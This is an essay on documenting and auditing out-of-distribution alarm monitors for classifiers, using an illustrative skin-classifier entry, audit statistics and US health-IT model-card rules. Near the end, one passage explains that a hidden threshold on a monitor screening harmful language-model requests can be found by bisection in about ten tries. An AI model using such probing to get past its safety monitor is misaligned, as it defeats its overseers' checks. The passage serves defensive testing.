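Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images to be deployed in safety-critical systems. They did not test disagreement across transformations, so their results do not show how well that signal would work during landing.

Their framework would nevertheless change how a developer documents such a signal. They use "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine just the input or related sensor data. They call any score based on a model's outputs, including disagreement between them, an "out-of-model-scope" monitor, because an alarm may mean that the input is unusual or that the model handles an ordinary input poorly. Like Guérin and colleagues, they would judge such monitors by whether the monitors catch wrong answers, so reporting an AUROC for detecting unfamiliar photographs would not be enough to document a disagreement score.

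## What would a checkable entry contain?

A checkable entry would let an outsider recompute the disagreement score and its threshold, and test the false-alarm rate on new inputs. A developer could fit one into the existing templates, although none has a field for it. The example below is for the skin classifier. Its figures are invented, and its format is not an existing standard.

### An illustrative entry

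| Field | Illustrative content | Error that could follow if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | version 2.1, softmax temperature 1 | a hospital applies the threshold to a retrained model whose scores differ |
| Meaning of OOD | a diagnosis outside the four listed; a new camera does not count | readers disagree about which flags are false alarms |
| Score formula | mean JS divergence (natural logarithms) between the original output and each transformed output | an auditor computes a different score and compares it with the same threshold |
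| Transformations | mirror image; crop that keeps 90% of width and height at a random position, with a seed computed from the image file | a second run gives a different score |
| Calibration data | 199 photographs from Hospital A, March 2026, one per patient, none used in training | training images or outdated images make the threshold wrong, and nobody notices |
| Threshold | 0.21, the tenth-highest calibration score; only higher scores raise a flag | the developer tests one threshold and sells another |
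| Intended false-alarm rate | 5%; range for 95% of calibration sets of this size: 2.4% to 8.4% | readers take 5% as exact |
| Realised false-alarm rate | Hospital A: 12 of 200 (6%); Hospital B: 40 of 200 (20%) | readers mistake a target for a result |
| Miss rate | warts: 36 of 80 (45%); dermatofibromas, a kind of harmless nodule: 56 of 80 (70%) | a detector that hardly ever raises a flag looks good |
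| Worst dataset | Hospital B for false alarms, dermatofibromas for misses | an average hides the place where the alarm fails |
| Known misses | dermatofibromas that the classifier calls moles in all three versions | a doctor takes the absence of a flag as proof that the disease is on the list |
| Action on a flag | the system withholds its diagnosis, and a dermatologist reviews the photograph within two days | flags pile up without anyone responding |
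| Events that require recalibration | a new model version, camera, hospital, transformation or list of diagnoses | an outdated threshold stays in use |

Small details of the formula, such as the base of the logarithm, can change the result. A photograph with a JS divergence of 0.15, calculated with natural logarithms, is below the threshold of 0.21, so the hospital's system accepts it. An auditor who used base-2 logarithms would get 0.22 and flag it.

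The random crop also needs a precise description. If the software used one seed for a whole day, each photograph's crop would depend on how many photographs came before it. Computing the seed from the image file avoids this. Software versions matter too, because two image libraries may resize the same crop slightly differently. Windmann and colleagues tell developers to record the code version, the library versions and identifiers that link the raw data to the preprocessing and data splits.

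The 40 flags at Hospital B are false alarms only because the entry's definition of OOD excludes photographs from a new camera. If the definition included them, the 160 unflagged photographs would be misses, a miss rate of 80%.

The calibration procedure sets the intended false-alarm rate, but the realised rate has to be measured, and that measurement is uncertain. If the detector flags 12 of 200 photographs, the measured rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The entry therefore gives counts as well as percentages.

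Developers should fill in these fields as they work. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings. They warn that details of how a team developed a system may be very difficult to reconstruct later.

### An audit of the 5% claim

Suppose the developer had claimed only "5% false alarms" and mentioned the 199 calibration photographs. An auditor could test the claim as follows:

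1. Collect 400 new photographs from Hospital A, one per patient, and have doctors confirm that each shows one of the four listed diagnoses.
2. Decide how to judge the result before running the detector.
3. Install the model version named in the entry and check that it reproduces a few published scores.
4. Run the detector on the 400 photographs and count the flags.

The photographs have to come from Hospital A. A high rate at Hospital B could mean only that the threshold does not transfer.

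The auditor counts 31 flags, or 7.75%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the expected number would be 20, and the probability of at least 31 would be

$$\sum_{k=31}^{400} \binom{400}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{400-k} \approx 1.1\%$$

So many flags would occur only about once in a hundred audits, which is strong evidence against a rate of exactly 5%.

It is not strong evidence that the developer made a mistake, because 7.75% is within the range for so small a calibration set. A fair test of the procedure allows for chance in both the calibration set and the audit. Let $r$ be the false-alarm rate of the threshold and $X$ the number of flags:

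$$r \sim \text{Beta}(10,\, 190), \qquad X \mid r \sim \text{Binomial}(400,\, r)$$

The probability of at least 31 flags is then about 9%. The table shows how it depends on the size of the calibration set.

| Calibration inputs | Chance of at least 31 flags in 400 |
|---|---|
| 199 | 9% |
| 999 | 3% |
| 9,999 | 1.3% |
| Rate known to be exactly 5% | 1.1% |

With 9,999 calibration inputs, the same audit would suggest a real problem, such as a change in the hospital's photographs since March. It would take about 41 flags, or 10%, to make the result a one-in-a-hundred event with 199 calibration inputs. The developer therefore has to publish the range along with the target, because without it the auditor cannot tell an unlucky calibration set from a faulty procedure.

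The hospital also needs to know how many alarms to expect. Combining the calibration set and the audit gives a Beta(41, 559) distribution for the alarm rate, with an average of 6.8% and a 95% range of about 5% to 9%. To get closer to 5%, the developer could set a new threshold using all 599 scores. The 95% range would then be 3.4% to 6.9%, but the auditor's photographs could no longer serve as an independent test.

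### What the auditor needs

To count the flags, the auditor needs new photographs and a way to run the detector on them. Other checks require different kinds of access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The entry alone | whether the range fits the number of calibration inputs, and whether percentages match counts |
| The 199 calibration scores | whether 0.21 really is the tenth-highest |
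| Scores and diagnoses for the test photographs | false-alarm and miss rates at any threshold, and the AUROC |
| New photographs and the system's alarms | the false-alarm rate on new data |
| Class probabilities for any submitted image | the score itself, by flipping and cropping images independently |
| Code and model weights | whether the software computes the score as described |

Without new data or access to the model, an auditor can find inconsistencies but not dishonest or careless choices of data. A list of 199 scores does not show whether the photographs were ordinary or whether the developer had trained on them. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosed information is difficult to verify, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. They report that companies can choose whether to give outside auditors access to their proprietary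 models, so a developer can refuse the most informative checks.

### A published evidence directory

EvaluatorDPT, a language model that can decline to decide, comes with much of this evidence. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained it to answer YES, NO or TBD. TBD means that the evidence is insufficient and that a person or another system should take over. The model does not compare transformed inputs, and a TBD answer does not mean that an input is OOD, but its thresholds raise the same documentation problems. The public release includes a directory with:

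- calibration reports and the data behind them
- threshold sweeps, which show how the results change as the threshold moves
- counts of each kind of error
- results for three random seeds
- commands for repeating the evaluation

Results at different thresholds help a user decide how often the system should withhold an answer. For example, withholding the model's least confident 10% of answers raised macro-F1 from 82.5% on all cases to 86.3% on the rest. In use, the system is meant to store the model version, class probabilities, threshold and final answer for each input, so a reviewer can reconstruct the decision.

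Readers can check some results from the published counts, without the model. Chandrasekaran lists 7,758 errors in 44,597 test cases, which gives an accuracy of 82.6%, the same as the reported figure.

The paper also shows why procedures need exact descriptions. The model's calibration error on the validation data is 0.0338 in one report and 0.0413 in another, which used a separate procedure. All three seeds gave identical results, but this shows only that the scoring is repeatable. As Chandrasekaran notes, new training runs could give different results.

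A reported figure can depend heavily on the test data. In the online model card *Evaluator v2*, Chandrasekaran reports that the model's TBD answers are correct 93% of the time, compared with 80% in the paper. The two models appear to be different versions, since one was trained on 181,000 examples and the other on about 419,000, but the mix of test cases can explain nearly all of the difference. TBD was the right answer for 60% of the card's test cases but only 32% of the paper's. In both tests, the model wrongly answered TBD in about 9% of the cases where the right answer was YES or NO. If the paper's model had kept its own error rates on the card's mix of cases, its TBD answers would also have been correct 93% of the time.

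A developer could make an OOD alarm look more reliable in the same way, by testing it on data with many OOD inputs. The illustrative entry uses false-alarm and miss rates because they do not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs.

The evidence directory has gaps. Chandrasekaran does not redistribute the raw training data, and the final data files do not record which source each example came from. The online card also requires users to get approval before running the model. An outsider can therefore check many of the calculations more easily than the data or the model.

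### Objections to publishing the entry

Developers could choose transformations or datasets that make their product look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of transformations on 80 photographs of unlisted diseases, and every combination has a true miss rate of 50%. If the results were independent, the best combination would typically appear to miss only about 40%. The bias would be smaller in practice because all 20 tests use the same photographs. The developer can avoid it by choosing a combination on one set of photographs and measuring the miss rate on another, and can also publish the number of combinations tried.

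A developer could still leave out a hospital with difficult data, so the auditor should choose some of the test data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between developers' performance claims and results in independent use.

A second worry is that readers will trust a single published number too much. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, 74% of participants trusted the information on a label for a medical AI device, and about 65% agreed that the label gave all the information they needed. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 33 participants (79%) considered labels necessary for AI tools used in their care, but some warned that labels could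 confuse people or oversimplify.

The risk of misleading readers is greatest if the label gives only "5% false alarms". A short summary could avoid this by including the failures: "The system flags about 1 in 20 ordinary photographs at Hospital A and 1 in 5 at Hospital B. It misses 7 in 10 dermatofibromas."

Patient privacy may prevent a hospital from publishing its photographs, but recalculating the threshold requires only the 199 scores. An auditor who needs the images could work inside the hospital. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the image files that changes if the files change. The auditor could then confirm that the hospital's files are the ones the developer used. For other confidential details, Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which companies already use in financial disclosures.

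Publishing the threshold might also help people evade the monitor. This is a minor concern for skin photographs, since patients have little reason to deceive the classifier, but a serious one for a monitor that screens harmful requests to a language model. A developer could publish the error rates and give the exact threshold and seeds only to auditors.

Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection, however. An attacker who can produce inputs with chosen scores and see which ones raise an alarm can find the threshold by bisection. Because JS divergence has a fixed maximum, the attacker needs only about ten tries to find it to within 0.001. A monitor that faces such attackers therefore needs a test in which the attacker knows the threshold, and the entry should include the result.

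### Do readers use the figures?

The most direct evidence comes from US health care and is discouraging. Since the start of 2025, certified health software has had to offer users model-card information about predictive tools, such as how developers built and tested them. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), the federal health IT office, ONC, wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed this information. Software developers had told ONC that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use it.

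ONC expected the information to help hospitals choose better tools. It estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but later found no evidence that the benefits had occurred.

In October 2026, ONC removed the requirement, effective 28 December 2026. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement. Developers may still have related duties under customer contracts, medical device rules and nondiscrimination laws, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

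People may have read the information even though there is no public evidence that they did. When ONC published its proposal, the requirement had been in force for only a year, and hospitals may not publish records of who opens such pages. The developers who reported low interest stood to save money if the requirement was removed. But the hospital association's support shows only that hospitals wanted the information to be available, not that they used it.

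The format may be part of the problem. The clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to know which patients the training data covered, what the performance figures meant in clinical terms and when not to use the system. They also wanted this information to be accessible and to fit into their work. They saw examples of three existing formats, including a model card, and found parts of them useful but thought none was sufficient on its own.

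A doctor who sees an alert from the skin classifier may need only two sentences: "This photograph may show a condition that the system does not recognise. About 1 in 20 ordinary photographs also trigger this alert." The full entry would mainly be for auditors. Staufer and colleagues' interviews with ten experts suggest that auditors are the most likely to read this detail, since they currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do.
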